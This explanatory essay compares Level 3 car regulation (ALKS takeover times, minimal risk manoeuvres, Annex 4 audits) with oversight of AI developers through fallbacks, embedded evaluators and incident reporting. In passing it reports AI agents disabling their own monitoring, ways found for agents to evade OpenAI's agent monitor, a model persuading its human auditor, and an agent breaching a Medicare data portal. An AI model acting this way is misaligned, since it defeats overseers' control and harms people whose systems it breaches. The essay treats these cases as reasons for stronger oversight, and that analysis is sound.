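These averages are well under ten seconds, but the slowest drivers matter most for safety. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) lists an experiment in which young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If the times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about one driver in 5,600 would need more than ten seconds. But takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. With a skewed (lognormal) curve with the same average and standard deviation, the figure would be about one in 125. An experiment with a few dozen people can't show which curve is right for the slowest drivers.

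Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crashes or to set a safe time limit. Reported averages can leave out people who never reacted, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Drivers can take over quickly but badly. In some experiments, drivers with little time braked or steered violently. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not establish that a takeover is safe, because its quality also depends on how well the driver understands the situation.

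Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and tabulated experiments in which the recommended time limits range from 5 to 15 seconds. From these experiments they calculate an average of 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself and another 6 seconds as a buffer. The total of 8.65 seconds is a little less than the regulation's ten. They argue that no fixed limit suits every driver and situation, and propose that the car predict how long its current driver will need. More time isn't always better, because a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

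This research supports the claim that ten seconds is enough for most alert drivers. It can't show that every driver will respond in time, so the car must also be able to stop by itself.

### Stopping in a motorway lane

That stop was one of the most disputed parts of the original regulation. The British Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2021) summarises 186 responses to a consultation. Several respondents thought stopping in an active lane was dangerous. Some thought ten seconds was too short for a driver to resume control, while others thought it was too long when a police car is trying to warn of danger.

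Thatcham Research, which assesses car safety for British insurers, objected that the rules did not let the car change lanes by itself. It also calculated that sensors with a range of 120 metres give a driver only four seconds to respond at motorway speed, when studies suggested that drivers need more than 15. The regulation requires the car itself to stop for a blocked lane, which weakens the second objection.

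Research on more highly automated cars supports the concern about stopping. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, write that stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe. "Minimal risk" means only the least risk available at the time, which may still be unacceptable. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a stop can count as a minimal risk manoeuvre only if the car has first analysed its surroundings.

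The 2022 amendments address the objection. The proposal that raised the speed limit also added rules for lane changes and the minimum risk manoeuvre (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). A car must now be able to change lanes during that manoeuvre to drive faster than 60 km/h, and it must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances.

The car normally waits three seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting a lane change, and it uses its indicators instead of the hazard lights while it moves over. If it detects no vehicle behind in the next lane, it must still allow for one just beyond the range of its sensors. On a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, it must assume this vehicle is approaching at 160 km/h. When the car moves to a slower lane, it should not make the other vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s² or let the gap fall below half a second.

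If a driver approaching in the next lane starts braking 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, a car changing lanes at 130 km/h needs about 31 metres of free lane behind it. If the car changing lanes first brakes for three seconds at 4 m/s², it slows to 87 km/h and needs about 76 metres. Slowing down early can therefore make it harder to reach the hard shoulder, and the manufacturer has to show that the car's sensors detect traffic far enough behind for the speeds at which it will change lanes.

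The amendments don't remove all the danger. The hard shoulder may be missing or occupied, and a car that has lost its rear sensors may have to stop where it is. Even then, the result is better than in an ordinary car whose driver has fainted, where nobody brakes. The objection carries more weight when the driver is healthy and merely slow. Kröger and Brettin also suggest excluding roads from the ODD if the car could not stop there at an acceptable risk.

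They also object that regulations say very little about what should happen after the stop. They listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimum risk manoeuvre and worked through five of them with groups of up to eight knowledgeable people. In most of these cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have driven on in conditions it was not designed for. Their cars rely on a remote operator to decide whether to move a stranded vehicle. A Level 3 car has a driver on board, but a driver who has not responded to ten seconds of warnings may be asleep or ill.

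### What an AI system can fall back to

Despite these weaknesses, an assessor can audit the car's fallback, because the design can meet three conditions:

- The system can detect the trigger. Engineers can disconnect a sensor and time the response.
- The fallback ends in a known state of low risk. The car is stationary with its hazard lights on, preferably outside the traffic lanes.
- The back-up does not depend on the part that failed. The second computer can brake without a command from the first.

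The third condition often requires a different design as well as a second copy. Kröger and Brettin point to nuclear power stations, where engineers could not make emergency power reliable enough just by adding more generators and needed generators of different designs.

An AI system can refuse a request, pause in the middle of a task or hand the task to a person, and its developer can withdraw the model.

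| Measure | Detectable trigger | Known low-risk state | Independent back-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Partly, since a dangerous request can look harmless | Usually | Only if a separate system can block the answer |
| Pausing an agent | Partly, since harmful steps can look like ordinary work | Only at stopping points planned in advance | Yes, if the agent cannot reach the controls |
| Handing over to a person | As for pausing | Only if the agent waits for a decision | Only if the person has records the agent did not write |
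| Withdrawing a model | Often only after someone reports a problem | Depends on who relies on the model | Yes, while the developer controls every copy |

Refusing leaves the user with no more help than before, which is a low-risk state for most dangerous requests. It is a worse outcome for someone who urgently needs to know whether two medicines are safe together. The main weakness is that the fallback may not be independent of the system it protects. If the model decides when to refuse, the same network has to detect the danger and respond to it, so a dangerous request that it fails to detect won't trigger a refusal.

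A separate classifier helps only while it is running, and Anthropic's contractor traffic went without its classifiers for eleven months. A driver cannot activate an ALKS until the system has passed its self-check. A developer could likewise have its service withhold answers unless the classifier confirms that it is working.

Pausing an AI agent can be unsafe, just as stopping a car in a motorway lane can be. If an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and deleting each old record after copying it, a pause halfway through would leave the company with two incomplete databases. The company can make a pause safer by keeping all the old records until someone has checked the new ones. Payments and emails are harder to undo, so the agent should pause before sending them rather than after.

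The controls must also work without the agent's cooperation. For example, a separate machine could cut off the accounts and network access of the agent and any other agents it has started. Developers cannot assume that the controls are independent, since ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents have weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. Developers could test a pause much as car engineers test a fault, by interrupting agents at random points in thousands of trial tasks and counting how often somebody could repair or safely continue the work.

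A person who takes over from a paused agent usually has more time than a driver but far more to understand. If the agent took 400 actions overnight and each needs 15 seconds of attention, the review takes 100 minutes. The agent can write a summary, but if the agent has gone wrong, the summary may be wrong too, so the person needs a record that the agent cannot change. In the scenario Mylius analysed, even a human auditor failed, because the model persuaded the auditor to agree with it.

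Developers could run their own takeover experiments by planting errors in an agent's work and measuring how many of them people find, and how quickly. They also need a rule for what the agent does when nobody answers its request. The car stops if the driver doesn't respond, but an agent that carries on without an answer has no such fallback.

Withdrawing a model has been tested at full scale. On 12 June 2026, the US government banned non-US nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later. The government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and then lifted the remaining restrictions. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump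 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

A developer can therefore recall a hosted model from all its users within about a day. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that this is possible because customers use the model on the company's servers rather than receiving the model itself. The episode is good evidence for one claim in the safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, that a developer can take a system offline quickly. It is not evidence that a developer would notice in time that a recall was needed, because the company acted on a government order rather than on its own monitoring.

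It is also unclear whether the withdrawal reduced the overall risk. The ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries as well as possible attackers. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that security expert Katie Moussouris concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity". A developer could limit such harm by moving customers to an older model whose risks it knows better, much as a car continues with partial operation. The developer would have to check beforehand that the older model doesn't have the same problem and that the servers can handle the traffic.

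None of this works for published weights, since a developer such as Moonshot cannot recall the copies. The developer's last chance to stop is before it publishes them.

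## Evidence from outside audits and from operation

The manufacturer produces nearly all the evidence for its own car, including the analyses, the simulations and most of the test results. An approval authority can't repeat that work, so under Annex 4 of the United Nations regulation it examines samples of the file, deliberately causes a fault and audits the organisation that built the car. After the sale, experience on the road provides a further check.

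### Following one hazard through the file

The authority, or the technical service acting for it, spot-checks some of the hazards and cyber threats in the manufacturer's analysis. For each one, it traces the safety argument from the documents to the measure built into the car.

Suppose an assessor chooses to examine spray from lorries, which can hide the lane markings from the camera. According to the formal package, the car relies on its last good picture of the lane during short gaps and requests a takeover if a gap lasts too long. The reasoning is in the confidential material, which the assessor reads at the manufacturer's engineering offices. The hazard analysis there assumes that spray never hides the markings for more than two seconds. The assessor can now ask where that figure comes from, which software version contains the timer, and how many validation drives took place behind lorries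 in the rain. If the figure comes from a single drive, the assessor has found a weakness that a dry test track would not reveal.

The authority also checks that the validation plans cover enough scenarios and that the manufacturer has completed them. It then requests tests on specific points that came up in the audit. In this example, the assessor could ask for a drive behind a lorry on a wet road.

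### One fault at a time

To check the safety concept, the authority must simulate an internal fault in at least one unit by feeding false signals to an electrical unit or a mechanical part. It observes how the car reacts and what information the driver receives. The results must agree with the manufacturer's summary of its hazard analysis.

The authority may test more units, but the annex forbids it to include several simultaneous failures in this check. The annex doesn't explain why, but one reason may be the number of combinations, since a system with 40 units has 40 single faults and 780 pairs. Because the check excludes pairs, the evidence about them comes from the manufacturer's fault trees.

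An assessor can still expose some shared weaknesses by introducing a single fault, such as the failure of a power supply that feeds both the radar and the camera. A single-fault test can't show what happens when one fault stays hidden for months before a second occurs.

It also has limited use for learned components. An assessor can make a pedestrian detector report an empty road and see whether another sensor triggers the brakes. This test shows what happens when the detector misses a pedestrian, but not how often it misses one when nothing is broken.

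### Auditing the organisation

The process audit covers the safety management system. The manufacturer must demonstrate that it has effective, up-to-date processes for managing safety from design to decommissioning, and that its staff follow them. These processes include managing requirements, testing, tracking and fixing failures, and releasing software. The departments for functional safety, operational safety and cybersecurity must communicate with one another, and suppliers need comparable systems. Independent internal auditors must periodically check that everyone follows the processes.

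An assessor might take one fault report from the previous year and follow it from discovery to repair. If an engineer closed the report without repeating the failed test, other engineers may have done the same. The assessor can then learn about the whole car from one sample, because the same habits affect every part of it.

Annex 4 sets no interval for repeating this demonstration to the authority. On 20 May 2026, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed requiring manufacturers to show at least every three years that their safety management systems still comply, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which lists the proposal as an informal document. This is sensible because a manufacturer may build and update a model for a decade, during which it can reorganise its safety department or change its main software supplier. Three years is still a long gap for software. A manufacturer that releases an update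 every three months would issue about a dozen between demonstrations, although changes that affect the approval need their own assessment.

### Who assesses, and who pays

Annex 4 requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and in ISO/PAS 21448, the forerunner of today's SOTIF standard, and to be able to link these to cybersecurity. They should demonstrate this with qualifications or training records. The annex doesn't mention competence in machine learning or statistics, so an assessor could meet its explicit requirements without knowing how to judge a training dataset. RDW, the Dutch authority, brought in its own data experts to review Tesla's statistics, but the annex doesn't require this.

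Manufacturers normally pay the technical services that assess their cars. They can also choose among services in several countries, since one country's approval is valid in others, so a strict service may lose customers to a lenient one. The authority limits this risk by designating the service and making the final decision itself. After the Volkswagen diesel scandal, the European Union also gave the Commission the power to test cars already on sale and to fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules, even if a lenient service missed the problem.

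### Samples, secrets and paper safety

How much a spot check reveals depends on how common the errors are. Suppose an assessor randomly checks 20 of the 200 hazards in a file. If the argument for one hazard is wrong, the assessor has a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 arguments are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 89%. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to catch a careless manufacturer than a careful one's single mistake. Assessors can improve these odds by choosing the hazards they consider most dangerous. The manufacturer also has to prepare all 200 arguments properly if it doesn't know which 20 the assessor will choose.

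Outsiders cannot repeat the check, because the analyses stay with the manufacturer. The secrecy is justified, since the file contains trade secrets and would help people who want to attack the car, but it also hides the assessor's mistakes. Any reader of the published safety case for SMIRK can notice that the evaluation uses a looser limit than the specification. In an ALKS file, only the few people who inspect the confidential material could notice such a discrepancy.

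The warning about "paper safety" applies to audits too, because an assessor who reads only the finished documents may approve an analysis that someone wrote to justify a settled design. To prevent this, the regulation requires the authority to verify that the manufacturer really uses the design and processes it describes. The fault test and the visit to the engineering offices serve this purpose. Assessors can also check dates. If the hazard analysis was written after the design was finished and no requirement changed because of it, it probably had no influence on the car.

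This answer is only partly convincing, since a manufacturer can follow its process faithfully and still overlook a hazard. An audit can establish that engineers held the required meetings and recorded the results, but the hazards they missed may become clear only once the cars are on the road.

### The Level 3 cars that reached customers

Road use of Level 3 cars has produced little evidence so far. Honda was the first to offer one, leasing 100 Legend saloons with a Level 3 traffic jam function in Japan from March 2021. It has since stopped making the Legend.

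Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot system at the end of 2021, and Nevada and California followed in 2023. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the system worked only in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, and on roads with a detailed map. It cost German buyers between €5,000 and €9,000. The new S-Class, launched in January 2026, and the revised EQS no longer offer it. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs. Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3 and expects to mass-produce Level 4 cars after 2030.

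BMW offered its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company has dropped the system from the facelifted model because of weak demand but is still developing the technology. The trade magazine Autohaus, in *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, likewise describes both German manufacturers as leaving Level 3 "for now". Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready but has shelved it without ever selling it, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

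These reports cite narrow conditions of use, high cost and little interest from buyers as the reasons, and none cites a safety problem. But the burden of proof is part of the cost. 快科技 points out that a Level 3 manufacturer takes on part of the responsibility, so it has to spend more on validation and accept more legal risk. A Level 2 system can drive in many more places, and the driver remains responsible. Strict rules for one product can therefore lead manufacturers to sell another that requires less proof.

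Public field data on Level 3 are scarce. Annex 4 requires manufacturers to monitor their cars but not to publish kilometres driven or crashes. Even a record with no fatal crashes would be weak evidence of safety. If 10,000 cars each used the system for 500 kilometres a year, they would cover 20 million kilometres in four years. With no fatal crash in that distance, the manufacturer could claim with the usual 95% confidence that such crashes happen less than once in about 7 million kilometres, whereas the human baseline assumed earlier was one in 500 million kilometres. A narrow ODD makes a car easier to approve, but customers then rarely use the system, so experience accumulates slowly.

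The cars already sold are still on the road, so their manufacturers have to keep monitoring a product they no longer sell.

### METR's place inside Anthropic

AI developers have also begun to let assessors into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to be experts in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

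Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but it has no veto over publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

This is a real change from the terms under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report to go on, and Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto weakens a published review even if the company never uses it, because readers can't know whether the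 company blocked other, less favourable reviews.

METR has also done a much deeper assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, which makes it more independent than a technical service in this respect, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

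SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is still not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline an audit. SE Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

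SE Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published several findings unwelcome to Anthropic. Those findings are some evidence that personal ties have not silenced METR, but they don't resolve the objection about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas METR works at Anthropic with Anthropic's permission.

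### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

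- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Their reasoning would reveal it.

This is close to a spot check under Annex 4, because the assessors start from specific safety claims and look for evidence that each is true. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks much like contract work.

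Transluce has published its conditions in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' unedited reasoning and the safety case documentation. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It doesn't pay Transluce but covers the computing costs.

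Transluce controls its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which are the models the public knows least about. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI declined, so readers can judge what the assessment missed.

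Rules about conversations are stricter still. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

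Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements are reasonable. Six people working for four months provide a substantial two person-years of outside examination, but people who can't talk freely to the staff will struggle to find problems that nobody has written down.

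| | Level 3 car | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the assessor gets in | Without inspection there is no approval | The company agreed to it | The company agreed to it, with a separate scope for each assessor |
| Main material | The file, the confidential analyses and the car | Internal tools and non-public data | Selected models, records and employees |
| Payment | Normally from the manufacturer | None for the assessment of research speed | None to Transluce |
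| Publication | Not required | By METR, with redactions that Anthropic can require | By the assessors, with redactions that OpenAI may request |
| Power after a bad finding | The authority can refuse approval | METR can publish it | The assessors can publish it, and Transluce can go to the board committee |

Publication is the only point in the comparison on which the AI arrangements are clearly better, because car buyers never see the technical service's assessment of the file.

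### Fault tests and company audits for AI

Two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, have run something like a fault test on an AI developer's safeguards. They spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (METR, October 2026) describes several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning runs had no monitoring when the test began. OpenAI now monitors every such run of its most capable models, according to "How we detect frontier model misalignment" (OpenAI, October 2026).

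This test went further than Annex 4 requires in that the researchers searched for weaknesses, whereas a car assessor may stop after simulating a fault in one unit. The test also led to a repair. But OpenAI was already using the agents, whereas a car with an unmonitored system would have failed its assessment before anyone bought it.

The process audit has a less developed counterpart in AI. The closest example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside each company over a fixed period, rather than judging one model before its release. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. If METR repeated this assessment regularly, it would resemble the demonstration that Germany and the United Kingdom want every three years, though AI companies change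 fast enough to justify a much shorter interval.

### Two corrections by an assessor

Assessors are most useful when they change what a file says. This has happened at least twice with Anthropic's risk reports.

In the first case, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that the summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see what had changed.

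The second case was more serious. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less sure of this in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

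The public statement was consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated the acceleration because a reader would probably have imagined something well short of a doubling. The difference mattered for the risk rating because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, and METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it. METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

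METR's own estimate is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR puts the current rate of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times. Even so, METR showed that the public wording was more reassuring than the material behind it, a discrepancy that someone with only the public report could not have found. An assessor looks for the same kind of discrepancy when comparing a car's safety concept with the confidential analyses.

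On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. The filing therefore doesn't establish that METR's review caused the change.

The public still can't check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement, much as car buyers trust the technical service.

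### Reporting what goes wrong

In-service reports can reveal problems that both the manufacturer and the assessor missed. An ALKS manufacturer must monitor crashes and other safety-relevant incidents that its system causes, correct any gaps it finds and update the cars. It must report critical incidents, such as a collision with another road user, to the authority. Annex 4 sets no deadline in days and doesn't require publication. In the United States, NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021 and publishes them.

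The rules for AI set more precise reporting deadlines. California's law normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, the deadline depends on the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

Developers' disclosures so far have come late. "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (Fortune, October 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister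 called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A three-month delay would be very unlikely after a car crash, because the other driver and the police know about it immediately, without the manufacturer's help. The victim of an AI agent may not notice a breach, so authorities may depend entirely on the developer to learn of it. A duty to report is therefore more important for AI. So is a rule about whom to tell, because a report to California's emergency office would not by itself inform a government on another continent.

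The 19 published cases give the public more information than it has about incidents with European Level 3 cars, and other developers can learn from them. But outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from them, because they don't know how many tasks OpenAI's agents completed in the same months or how many incidents the company missed. A rise in published cases next year could mean that the agents had become worse or that the company had become better at detecting incidents.

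### Who can refuse approval

For an ALKS, a type-approval authority can refuse the application or later withdraw the approval. It must report either decision to the other countries that apply the regulation, so a manufacturer that fails in one country can't easily hide the failure when it applies in another. The manufacturer has to convince the authority that the car is safe before it can be approved, and any doubts count against the application.

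None of the assessors at Anthropic or OpenAI has this power. METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate, yet the model stayed on sale. If a technical service had found the evidence in an ALKS file inadequate, the authority would have had a reason to refuse approval, even if the service believed the car was probably safe.

Governments can intervene, but mostly after release. In the European Union, a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to approve its Model Report. The Commission can later fine the company or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. California can seek penalties for false statements and missing reports, but it does not require developers to get its approval before release.

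The US federal government came closest to a refusal in June, when it used export controls to force Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market. Lawfare describes the resulting practice as a "de facto" licensing system. It differs from type approval, where a car manufacturer can read in advance which documents and tests the authority will require. The American framework for early access to new models is officially voluntary, and the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement, so a developer preparing a convincing file for the US government has no equivalent of Annex 4 to follow.
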